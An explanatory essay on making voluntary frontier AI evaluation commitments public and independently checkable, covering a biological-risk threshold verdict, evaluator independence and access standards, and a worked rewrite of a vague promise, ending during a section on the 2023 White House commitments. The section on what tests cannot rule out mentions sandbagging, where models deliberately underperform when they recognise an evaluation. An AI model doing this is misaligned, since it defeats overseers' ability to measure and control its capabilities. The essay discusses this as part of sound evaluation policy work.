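# What makes voluntary frontier AI evaluation commitments public and independently verifiable

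## What frontier model evaluations are and who checks them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. An evaluation is a structured test of what such a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers run evaluations to learn, among other things, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a defended network. Much of this testing stems from voluntary commitments, which are promises that no law requires. Companies made these commitments at the White House in 2023, at a summit in Seoul in 2024 and under a White House accord in 2026.

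A developer usually turns the promise into a safety framework, a published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do at each level of risk. The framework sets capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer has committed to stronger safeguards. With each new model, the developer publishes a model report, often called a system card, in which it describes its tests and states which thresholds the model has reached. Most people checking whether the developer kept its promise have little evidence beyond that statement.

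### One test, from task to verdict

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. Its testers had to decide, among other things, whether the model had crossed a threshold called CB-2, for novel chemical and biological weapons. Under the company's safety framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model crosses this threshold if it can replace the human experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. Footnotes partly define these terms. The attackers are a team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. Without the model, they would have to recruit from a pool of perhaps hundreds of experts. The weapon could do damage on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

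Testers can't directly check whether a model could help build a weapon without starting to build one, so they test abilities that a weapons project would need. In the Mythos 5.1 system card, Anthropic describes one such test, which it ran with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. The model receives a set of RNA sequences, each with a laboratory measurement, but isn't told what was measured. It has to predict the values for a second set of sequences, then design new sequences that would score as high as possible. Dyno has not published the sequences, so it is very unlikely that the model saw the answers in training.

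Anthropic gave the model two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and one million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), and ran eight attempts. Dyno graded the attempts with the same rubric it had used for 57 people from the top of the American job market in machine learning for biology, who had two to three hours each. The prediction score is a Spearman correlation, which is 1 when the model ranks the sequences in the right order and near 0 when it guesses. The design score is the true value of the best sequence proposed. Anthropic had set two thresholds in advance for the model's average score, the 75th percentile of the human scores and the best human score.

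Mythos 5.1 passed the lower mark on both scores. On prediction it also beat the 90th-percentile human, and one of its eight attempts beat the best human. Anthropic concluded that the model matches the top performers in that job market on this kind of task but does not cross CB-2.

The two conclusions are compatible because Anthropic treats the RNA test as "necessary but insufficient". A model that failed it would probably lack the dangerous ability, but one that passes may lack it too. Anthropic relied mostly on human judgement to decide the matter. It had experts try to plan catastrophic attacks with the model's help and rate how much the model added, from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights that a world-leading specialist could give. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists rated the model as equal to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. The reviewers complained of unoriginal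 ideas and of confident plans that didn't hold up when challenged.

Some of the evidence pointed the other way. In an exercise on defending crops against an engineered pathogen, graders could not reliably tell the plans of general microbiologists from those of plant-disease specialists. Anthropic accepts that the model helped the generalists largely close the gap in expertise, which is uncomfortably close to what CB-2 covers.

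### What the verdict leaves open

A reader told only that Mythos 5.1 stayed below the threshold would not know which version was tested. Developers save many snapshots of a model during training, and some versions, which Anthropic calls "helpful-only", lack the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. The card's summary of findings gives the final snapshot as the version used for all the risk evaluations. Two pages later, Anthropic explains that it used several snapshots, and that its red-teamers (the people who probe a model for dangerous uses) generally worked with an earlier, helpful-only one. This was reasonable, since refusals would have lowered the scores. But Anthropic suspects that the helpful-only version shows the disqualifying weaknesses somewhat more strongly than the finished model, and it lowered its confidence slightly as a result. It says the finished model also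 readily shows similar weaknesses.

An outsider also wouldn't know how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's full ability. This effort is called elicitation, and it includes prompts, tools, extra training and repeated attempts. In a second round of the RNA test, Anthropic allowed 24 hours and two million tokens, and supplied eight graded reports of attempts by an earlier model. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure, so the two-hour score was not the model's limit. We can't tell from the published results how much of the gain came from the extra time and how much from the graded reports, because Anthropic changed both at once.

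Anthropic wrote the CB-2 threshold itself and revised it in May 2026. Under its policy, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The company also declines to name in advance the tests that would show whether a model has crossed the threshold. It argues that fixed tests can miss new risks or trigger too early, and that its most accurate tests change often. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the next model, released in November, also fell short of CB-2, but asked what higher number would have triggered it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz objected that the May wording covers only the replacement of scarce experts and ignores other routes to a new weapon.

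Other companies set different thresholds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) compares three developers' approaches to cyber risk. OpenAI's thresholds depend on what a model can do, such as automating an attack on a reasonably hardened target from start to finish. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much additional harm is expected. A model can therefore exceed OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's February 2026 framework had no cyber threshold.

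Anterola and colleagues would replace this with a common floor in units of expected harm. For each route of attack *j* they multiply the number of attempts a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm per success:

E[H_j] = N_j × P_j × h_j

They then subtract the same product for a world without AI and add up the differences. For cyber attacks, this gives a number, but it rests on their own illustrative values. For biology, they found the evidence too limited to give a defensible number. Some of the vagueness in CB-2 is therefore unavoidable for now, because nobody yet knows how to write that threshold as a score.

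A verdict of "below" can also cover very different levels of confidence and risk. When Anthropic placed the earlier Claude Mythos 5 below CB-2, it added that this was "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and that the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Someone who heard only the verdict would have missed these caveats, which were the most important part of what the company reported.

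### Who does the testing

Developers do most of the testing of their own models. Anthropic, for example, ran most of the Mythos 5.1 evaluations itself. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) quotes Rumman Chowdhury, who heads Humane Intelligence, describing the standard practice as one where "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Developers have the best access to their models and know them better than anyone, but they also want to release them.

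Some developers hire contractors to help with evaluations. For a trial of whether Claude helps novices plan to acquire a bioweapon, Anthropic recruited participants through two staffing firms, SepalAI and Mercor, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days, some groups with only basic internet resources and others with a version of Claude without safeguards. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) found no comparable trial at six other companies. Hiring an outside grader makes it harder for a developer to manipulate the scores. But the developer still decides what to test and what to publish, and Deloitte had no say in whether the model had crossed a threshold.

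An independent evaluator reaches and publishes its own conclusion. METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous capabilities, used non-public material from Anthropic to review the part of the company's February 2026 risk report which argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, which a contractor would be unlikely to do. For the CB-2 verdict on Mythos 5.1, outside firms helped to build, run and grade the biology tests, but the card names no outside body that reviewed the verdict itself.

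Government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, are also independent of the developer, though they answer to ministers and may report to them in private. According to Stanford HAI, OpenAI counts its partnerships with such institutes among its specialist third-party assessments. Institutes may also have access to classified information that other testers cannot buy. To judge whether a model would help a hostile state, a tester needs to know what that state can already do, and Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that this information is classified.

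### Public and verifiable

A company can publish its promise, its method or its results without publishing the others. Anthropic has published its promise as a framework on its website, with a log of changes. For the RNA test, the card gives the results and most of the method (the time limits, the scoring and the human comparison). Readers still cannot check the scores, because the sequences are secret and outsiders cannot get access to the helpful-only model.

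Before releasing its Code World Model for anyone to download, Meta tested it partly on private sets of high-risk biology tasks. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta judged that an open release was unlikely to add to the risk of catastrophe. Outsiders can run the model as often as they like, but they don't have access to the private tasks.

A public commitment can still be too vague to verify. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 10% for how well it had quantified its thresholds. That developer's biology threshold referred to enabling a person "with only introductory biology experience" to develop a weapon, but included no test score. Two honest people could look at the same results and disagree about whether the model had reached the threshold.

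A check can also be serious when the evidence is secret. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR read the unredacted version and commented publicly on the quality of the analysis and on the passages Anthropic had removed. A reader who trusts METR learns more from this than from a page of scores. The weakness is that Anthropic supplied the material. A promise is fully verifiable only if an independent party can decide whether the company kept it, using evidence the company did not select.

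### Why companies withhold detail

The case for secrecy is strongest in biology. Anthropic's experts rated the attack scenarios they had developed with Mythos 5.1 as largely feasible. Publishing the transcripts so that outsiders could check those ratings would mean publishing attack plans. In another test, the model has to design DNA fragments that evade screening at gene-synthesis companies, and publishing a successful answer would show readers how to do the same.

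Publishing a test's questions also spoils the test, because the questions get into training data and later models may score well from memory. Sceptics tend to give this argument too little credit, since a spoiled test is useless to outsiders too. Dyno has its own reason to keep the RNA task private, because it appears to use the task to assess job candidates.

*What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) considers the security and trade-secret risks of sharing each item of information. Details of how a company guards its model weights (the files that make up the model) could show a thief where to look. Rivals could infer costs and performance from the computing power used in a training run, and when to expect a release from the run's dates. Anthropic also lists personal privacy and legal duties, including export controls and contracts with third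 parties, as grounds for redaction.

Cost and delay are more mundane but probably matter as much. Few people are qualified to judge a plan for a novel pathogen. Anthropic dropped a three-month testing cycle in 2024, saying the pace pushed its teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. Its policy gives outside reviewers of a risk report 30 days. Mythos 5.1 came out in September and its successor in November, so a month-long review of every model would take up much of the time between releases. A company that waits while its competitors do not will lose customers, and may reasonably doubt that waiting makes anyone safer.

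These are good reasons not to publish certain things, but much weaker reasons to keep outsiders from checking them, because a reviewer under a confidentiality agreement can read a dangerous transcript without posting it. Under the Seoul commitments, companies may withhold sensitive details from the public but should still share them with trusted actors, including their home governments. Belfield suggests, for instance, that a company state publicly whether its security is good enough and give the specifics to its government. Concerns about cost and delay are harder to address this way, since a confidential review takes as long as a public one.

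### What a test cannot rule out

However much access testers have, they can learn from a success that a model can do a task, but from a failure only that it failed with those prompts, tools and budget. Barnett and Thiergart write that evaluations give a lower bound on ability but cannot give an upper one.

In one older example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a benchmark's set of buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw. Other researchers then built better scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and guides its steps. With it, the same model exploited 71% on a single try and 100% with several. Anyone who had certified the model as harmless based on the first result would have been wrong.

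A model might also underperform on purpose if it recognises a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that the company's models may notice evaluations more often than it believes.

The situation is a little better for misuse, because testers only need to draw more capability out of the model than an attacker could. A helpful-only version gives them an advantage as long as nobody steals the weights. That may be enough against amateurs, but Barnett and Thiergart doubt it is enough against a state with its own experts and years to spend.

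An outsider with the right access can therefore verify that a company ran a particular test on a particular version with a particular budget and reported the score correctly, but nobody, including the company, can verify that the model lacks the ability. Anthropic has partly accepted this. It writes that it cannot say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 crosses the lower threshold, CB-1, which concerns known weapons, so it treats the model as though it does and applies the safeguards. For CB-2, it still relies on the experts' finding that the model does not reach the threshold, although it has restricted access to some of the model's biology abilities.

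## Proposed standards for independent evaluation

An outsider can check that a company ran the tests it promised only if the promise is clear and the company lets the outsider in on workable terms. Between December 2025 and September 2026, evaluators, academics and government institutes wrote down what those terms should be. The companies had given their own view a few months earlier, through an industry body. None of these documents amounts to a complete test, but together they suggest eight questions to ask of any promise to evaluate a model:

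1. Has the company published the text of the promise?
2. Does the text fix who does what, to which models and by when, so that an outsider could recognise a breach?
3. Do the methods and results appear in enough detail to check?
4. Is the evaluator independent of the company in ownership, pay and selection?
5. Does the evaluator have enough access for the claim it is testing?
6. Who can redact, delay or veto the evaluator's report?
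7. Must the company respond to the findings?
8. Does the company disclose revisions of the promise and departures from it?

The documents cover independence, access and redaction in the most detail. They contain much less about what a company must do after reading the report.

### Promises that a company could break

Companies publish their safety frameworks but seldom their agreements with evaluators, even though much of a framework's value depends on those agreements. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers who give an assessor non-public information typically do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. The developer can then strongly influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and how much of it is published.

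Transparency about those terms is one of the five conditions in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations. The letter concerns embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access close to that of its employees. More than a hundred people had signed it when it was published on 18 September.

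Publishing a promise doesn't help much if no conduct would break it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of outsiders "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. A commenter quoted in *Independent Evaluations*, by the US government agency NTIA, wanted AI audits to stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions, since auditors might be liable for false assurance. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by the evaluator Apollo Research, similarly describes the evaluator's job as verifying or falsifying the developer's safety claims.

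Cotra is right about claims such as "the risk of catastrophe is very low", because there is no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. But a promise to test is about the company's own conduct, so the company can make it as precise as it likes. For example, the statement "Two organisations had this model for twenty days" is either true or false regardless of the state of the science.

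### Methods and results in checkable detail

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which gives guidance to third-party evaluators. The network's ten members are governments and groups of governments, including the UK, the US, Japan, Kenya and the EU. An evaluator following the guidance first writes down why it is running a test and exactly what the test should measure, including what the definition leaves out. It then checks whether the test measures this, for instance by reading the questions and considering whether the model saw the answers in training. If software does the grading, people should also grade a sample.

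Evaluators often adjust their prompts between runs to improve a model's performance. The network recommends that they record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Anthropic would have had to allow more time and supply the graded reports in separate runs to follow this advice in the RNA test of Mythos 5.1.

The network's guidance, however, covers only tests that software can grade. It excludes the interpretation of results, expert assessments, tests of safeguards, and trials of whether a model helps people do something dangerous. It leaves most of the special problems of testing agents (models that use tools over many steps) to other documents. The CB-2 verdict on Mythos 5.1 rested mainly on expert judgement, so the guidance would not have helped an evaluator with the main basis for that verdict.

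Developers partly agree with researchers and government institutes on what to publish. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a model report should disclose about each chemical or biological test. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* advises stating a test's purpose and the contexts to which its results apply. Britain's AISI summarises the Canadian position as maximum transparency combined with "selective disclosure", under which evaluators withhold dangerous datasets and insights into jailbreaks, the tricks that get past a model's safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, accepts in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) that fuller disclosure builds trust and helps other researchers replicate a study, but warns of complex trade-offs.

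None of the proposed standards calls for publishing weapons-related test questions online. The harder questions are who decides that a passage is too dangerous to publish and whether anyone other than the developer has read it.

### AEF-1 and the independence of evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum published its standard, *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, founded and chairs the Forum. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes AEF-1, to which METR staff contributed, as a standard on independence, access and transparency. The standard comes with a checklist that evaluators can fill in for each evaluation. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, follows an expanded version of it in every assessment.

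Clause 2.2 requires that the "system provider", the company whose model is under test, "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". This rules out a developer's subsidiary from evaluating its models. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that it doesn't rule out a rival's subsidiary, which might have its own reasons to find fault. In April 2025 Anthropic invested in Goodfire, an interpretability company, and in November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its assessors. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it, but the stake alone would not bar the arrangement. The public announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

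Clause 2.4 requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest clearly. One checklist item is whether anyone on the evaluation team is simultaneously working for the company or a direct competitor. An evaluator who left the company last month or starts there next month can truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman found that the team in METR's autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic included someone in talks with Anthropic about a job, and that the answer on the form was still "No". The journal *PNAS*, in contrast, counts competing interests from the previous 48 months. The checklist also wouldn't cover an evaluator who had given his shares in the company to his sister.

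These gaps are real, though some are in the checklist rather than the standard. A job offer is a potential conflict of interest, so the general duty in clause 2.4 should cover it. Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own list of disclosures, so METR did tell readers about them even though the form had no question about them. Disclosure still has limits, because a reader who learns that an evaluator was discussing a job with the company can't tell how much less to trust the report.

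The September letter is stricter on ownership. Its signatories want evaluators that no frontier AI company owns or governs, including rivals of the company being evaluated. They also want evaluators to have no other significant business with these companies, to accept no payment that depends on their findings, and to be protected from retaliation such as lawsuits and loss of funding. A company could still decline to invite a critical evaluator back, and its reason would be hard to prove.

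None of this stops companies from choosing their own evaluators, which is probably the biggest weakness. Many assessors are small, and Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* describes how easily they can become financially dependent on the companies they assess. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms, so that companies cannot shop around for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between the companies and the auditors. They also want urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes further and proposes a body to handle accreditation and funding. Its premise is that safety claims still rest on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they picked.

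Some critics may still doubt the evaluators' independence. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces the money and careers behind the association's twelve members and finds that many have ties to the AI industry and to the same charitable funders. One METR board member, for example, was also a founding adviser to Transluce. Shared funders don't make a finding wrong, but they do mean that two evaluators who agree may be less independent of each other than they look.

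### How much an evaluator needs to see

AEF-1 requires evaluators to have "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". This is the right principle, because testing whether a chatbot refuses rude requests requires less access than testing whether a model hides its abilities. But it doesn't specify what a company must provide. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) provides a scale. It separates access to the model, information about it and time to work on it, because an evaluator can have plenty of one and little of another.

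With "black-box" access, the evaluator sends the model questions and reads the answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. "Grey-box" access adds a limited view of the model's workings, such as log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each word. These help with rare behaviour. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a thousand attempts, someone who sees only answers may need thousands of attempts to notice. "White-box" access opens up everything, including the ability to train the model further, for example to remove its refusals. Charnock and colleagues combine these with levels of information to get three access levels:

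| Level | Access to the model | Information from the company | Where it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

Time before release varies just as widely. Some evaluators get none, some get a few days, and a few get more than 20 working days. Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In a week, an evaluator can run existing tests but will struggle to build new ones or find out why a test gave an odd result.

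Giving evaluators more access brings risks, which Charnock and colleagues address. Log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and design. A malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only version to plan a cyberattack. Most of the remedies they list, such as temporary accounts, document rooms on the company's premises and logs of who opened which file, are common in other industries. An evaluator can also study some of a model's internals through a controlled interface, without holding the weights.

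The letter's signatories ask for more than any of the three levels. They want embedded evaluators to have the same access as a company's highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties. This includes access to the relevant systems and offices, and candid one-to-one conversations with staff. Conversations matter because many promises concern the company as well as the model. For example, an evaluator could have white-box access to a released model and never learn that the company was already using a stronger one internally.

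Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. Under their proposal, an audit would cover misuse, unintended model behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction. Auditors would examine the whole organisation, including how it makes safety decisions. They would choose their own measures instead of only checking the company's.

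The paper grades audits by how much confidence a reader can place in them, using four AI Assurance Levels:

- **AAL-1** corresponds to the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the starting point for all frontier AI.
- **AAL-2** involves more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
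- **AAL-3** requires auditors to take still less for granted. The authors don't think it is feasible yet.
- **AAL-4** would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. It isn't feasible yet either.

The abbreviations for access level (what the company gives the evaluator) and assurance level (how far others can rely on the conclusion) are easy to confuse. If only AAL-4 can rule out serious deception, no audit possible today would reliably catch a company that set out to fool its auditors. For now, a "verified" promise is one that an independent party has checked on the assumption that the company isn't committing fraud. Such checks are still useful, because many broken promises probably result from haste or vague wording rather than fraud.

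### After the evaluator has written the report

A company that controls what the evaluator publishes can undo most of the benefit of these standards. The letter's signatories would allow redaction only for a limited time and only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety. The list is sensible, but "intellectual property" could cover almost anything in an AI company. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish that fact because its terms allowed it to disclose redactions and to state whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Without that right, readers would have seen a report with less evidence and not known why.

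Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. They also propose sending the unredacted report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. The letter likewise calls for prompt and unfiltered communication between evaluators and boards. Boards, and sometimes regulators, would then learn of critical findings even when the public can't read them.

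None of the letter's five conditions requires a company to respond to an evaluator's findings, though. A company could meet all five, publish a damning report in full and still release the model without addressing it. Apollo Research, an experienced evaluator, warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in decisions about development. This warning is the best support for asking whether a company must respond.

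Two sources support disclosing changes. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists an intention to update the policy, and a protocol for doing so, among the features these policies share. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to carry conditions and to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold, since a change to the model can make a finding misleading within days. Neither quite covers the case where a company leaves its commitment unchanged but misses a deadline without disclosing it. A duty to report departures would have to cover that case explicitly.

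### The companies' case

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published four months before AEF-1, presents the developers' view. It describes what member companies do or have considered doing, and it expressly sets no standard. Companies use outsiders to confirm their own work by rerunning tests, reviewing methods or checking reasoning; to try different methods, including attacks on the model's safeguards; and to supply expertise or extra staff.

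Much of the industry body's position is similar to the evaluators'. It wants assessors with independent judgement, sound methods and knowledge of the field, and it accepts that different kinds of assessment need different access. It suggests that an outside check would be most useful when a developer reports that a model falls just short of a dangerous threshold, and that someone else should then rerun the tests. It also accepts that outsiders can catch errors in the original tests.

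The disagreement is over who decides when to use outside assessment and how deep it should go. The report leaves both decisions to companies, which would use it "where appropriate" and in the way they consider most useful. Assessors receive "only the minimum information necessary". A company's own staff can sometimes do open-ended testing if they are sufficiently independent of the original team. The report doesn't give assessors a right to publish, and it leaves protocols for sharing findings to future work.

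The companies have some good arguments. There are few qualified assessors, their methods vary in quality, and no technical standards exist for this kind of testing. Exact replication is difficult because a model can answer the same question differently each time, and replication may require prompts or infrastructure that the company can't safely share. The evaluators concede much of this. Brundage and colleagues list increasing the supply of auditors without lowering quality as one of the most urgent problems. On secrecy, they respond that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security firms they hire to attack their networks.

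I find the companies' worry about competition harder to dismiss.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluator who works at several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. A confidentiality agreement can't make the evaluator forget what they have learned. Anthropic gave a similar reason for redacting METR's assessment, saying it had removed information that could speed up other developers.

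The evaluators have a stronger reply on "the minimum information necessary". If the company decides what is necessary, an assessor can't know what it hasn't seen, and the assessor's conclusion rests on evidence the company selected. "Where appropriate" has a simpler defect. A company can't break a commitment worded that way, because a developer that never invites anyone can say that no occasion was appropriate.

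Conrad Stosz of Transluce is the lead author of AEF-1, signed the letter and co-wrote the auditing paper, whose other authors include staff at METR and Apollo Research. These organisations have an interest in the proposals, because rules that require more outside evaluation would bring them more work and influence. This is a reason to check the proposals against practice in other industries, as Bak-Coleman does, but the argument about "where appropriate" holds regardless of who makes it.

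At least one developer has since moved closer to the evaluators' position. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic accepts that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally, and announces employee-like access for a team from METR.

### One promise, rewritten

Suppose an invented company, Larkfield, announces, "We will have outside experts test our models before release." Larkfield could keep this promise by paying two consultants to spend an afternoon with one of its five models the day before launch, and never publishing what they found. The eight questions show what to add to the promise.

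Larkfield should publish a dated text of its commitment, along with the agreements that put it into practice. If the commitment appeared only in an interview, Larkfield can later dispute what it meant.

> Larkfield publishes this promise and its contracts with evaluators on its website.

The promise needs to define "experts", "test", "our models" and "before release". "Our models" is the hardest to define. If the promise covers only models with a new name, Larkfield can avoid it by releasing a new model under an old name, so it is safer to define a model by its weights.

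> At least 30 working days before Larkfield offers a model to anyone outside its staff, it gives the model to two outside organisations. Each spends at least 20 working days testing whether the model can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. This applies to every model whose weights differ from those of a model already tested.

Small updates would also have to wait, which is a significant drawback. Larkfield could add a shorter test for them, similar to the lighter access that Charnock and colleagues suggest for minor updates. The clause also leaves out models that Larkfield uses only internally. Brundage and colleagues would object to that, but readers can see the omission.

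**Methods and results.** Larkfield needs to let readers judge how hard the evaluators tried, without publishing a guide for attackers.

> By the day of release, each organisation publishes which versions it tested, its tools, time limits and number of attempts, all its scores and the reasoning behind its conclusion. Either organisation may withhold dangerous material that the other has read.

To keep evaluations independent, Larkfield should not choose its own examiners. A four-year ban on former employees, modelled on the *PNAS* rule, might exclude everyone who is qualified, so this version bars only recent employees and requires examiners to disclose any earlier employment at Larkfield.

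> A charity that Larkfield does not control chooses both organisations and pays them a fixed fee from money that Larkfield deposits each January. No AI developer owns a stake in either organisation, governs it or buys other services from it. Nobody on the test teams has worked for an AI developer in the past year or is discussing a job with one. Team members disclose any work for an AI developer, and any relevant interests of close relatives, from the past four years.

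The commitment concerns what the model can do, so evaluators need access to a version that doesn't refuse requests. If it concerned whether the model conceals its goals, they would need to examine the model's internals more closely.

> Each organisation receives the version for release, a version without refusal training, log-probabilities for both, and Larkfield's own test results.

**Control of the report.** Larkfield's lawyers would object most strongly to this clause, because it omits the intellectual property exception that even the evaluators' letter allows.

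> Larkfield has five working days to request cuts, and may request them only to remove personal data, details of its security or instructions for causing harm. The report marks every cut, and its authors may state whether their conclusion depends on the removed material. Larkfield cannot otherwise change, delay or stop the report.

A duty to reply to the findings is easy to verify, but a company can satisfy it with a bland letter. The findings carry more weight if they are tied to thresholds that Larkfield has already published.

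> Before release, Larkfield publishes a reply to each finding. If either organisation concludes that the model has reached a threshold in Larkfield's safety framework, Larkfield does not release it until the safeguards required at that threshold are in place.

**Revisions and departures.** The notice period has to be longer than the testing period. Otherwise Larkfield could change the rules for a model that was already doing badly.

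> Larkfield announces any change to this promise 60 working days before it takes effect and keeps the old text online. It reports any breach within five working days of discovering it.

Suppose Larkfield releases a model on Monday 1 June, and the evaluators' reports show that they received it on Monday 4 May. They had it for about 20 working days before release, not the 30 Larkfield promised. Anyone can compare the dates and see that Larkfield broke its commitment, although the same release would have met the commitment as originally worded.

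The stranger still can't check whether the model Larkfield gave the evaluators is the one it released. If the evaluators accessed the model through Larkfield's servers, they had to trust the company that the two were the same, as auditors at AAL-1 often must. An evaluator on the premises could compare digital fingerprints of the tested and released weights.

Larkfield might reasonably object that 30 working days, or six weeks, is a long time to hold back a finished model. It could cut the period to ten days. The evaluators would then find less, making the commitment less useful, but outsiders could verify just as easily whether Larkfield had kept it.

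## The 2023 White House commitments

Larkfield's original one-sentence promise is only a little vaguer than the commitments real companies have made. On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration, the first major set that leading AI companies had made to a government. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, signed a revised text in September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

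The July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), is a few pages long and covers topics from watermarks to cancer detection. Two of its eight commitments concern evaluation. In the first, companies commit to "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems", which means probing them for dangerous uses. They promise to develop a testing regime for major releases, "including drawing on independent domain experts". The tests should give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, tool use, self-replication and bias. In the sixth commitment, companies promise to publish a report on each significant new model, which should include the safety evaluations and "the results of adversarial testing conducted to evaluate the model's fitness for deployment".

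### Room for interpretation

The July commitments apply only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. A company could therefore release its most powerful model yet without having to test it under the commitments, if the model were slightly weaker than GPT-4. It is also unclear whether "current" refers to the time of signing or of release. If it refers to release, the threshold rises whenever a competitor launches a more powerful model, and the commitments apply only to whichever company is ahead.

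The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, instead covers models more powerful than the company's own best, so it also applies to companies behind the frontier. It still leaves out a smaller model that is weaker overall but more dangerous in one area, such as biology.

Neither text defines an independent expert or specifies how many a company needs, what access they get or how long they have. Larkfield's use of two consultants for an afternoon would probably meet the commitment. The July introduction describes a duty to make products safe before releasing them to the public, but the numbered commitment on red-teaming sets no deadline.

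Companies must report tests for dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose", and each company judges that for itself. An exception for dangerous material is reasonable, but the company doesn't have to show anyone else what it withholds. The September text loosens the testing commitment further, because companies need to give attention to the listed risks only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and a company may have to test for a risk to find out whether it is relevant.

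Neither text requires a company to do anything if a test goes badly. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, pointed out that senior staff need not see the red-team results before deciding on a release, and that outside experts might test an earlier version of the model instead of the final one. The second concern still applied three years later, when Anthropic's red-teamers generally worked with an earlier snapshot of Mythos 5.1.

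There were no agreed standards for such tests in 2023, and the July text presents the commitments as a first step towards binding law. The drafters could still have set a deadline or a minimum number of testers.

### Thirty yes-or-no questions

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined whether the companies had kept their commitments. The commitments contain no criteria for success, so the researchers turned phrases from the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators and wrote a criterion for each. The red-teaming commitment, for example, became three indicators: internal red-teaming, external red-teaming, and coverage of all the listed risks.

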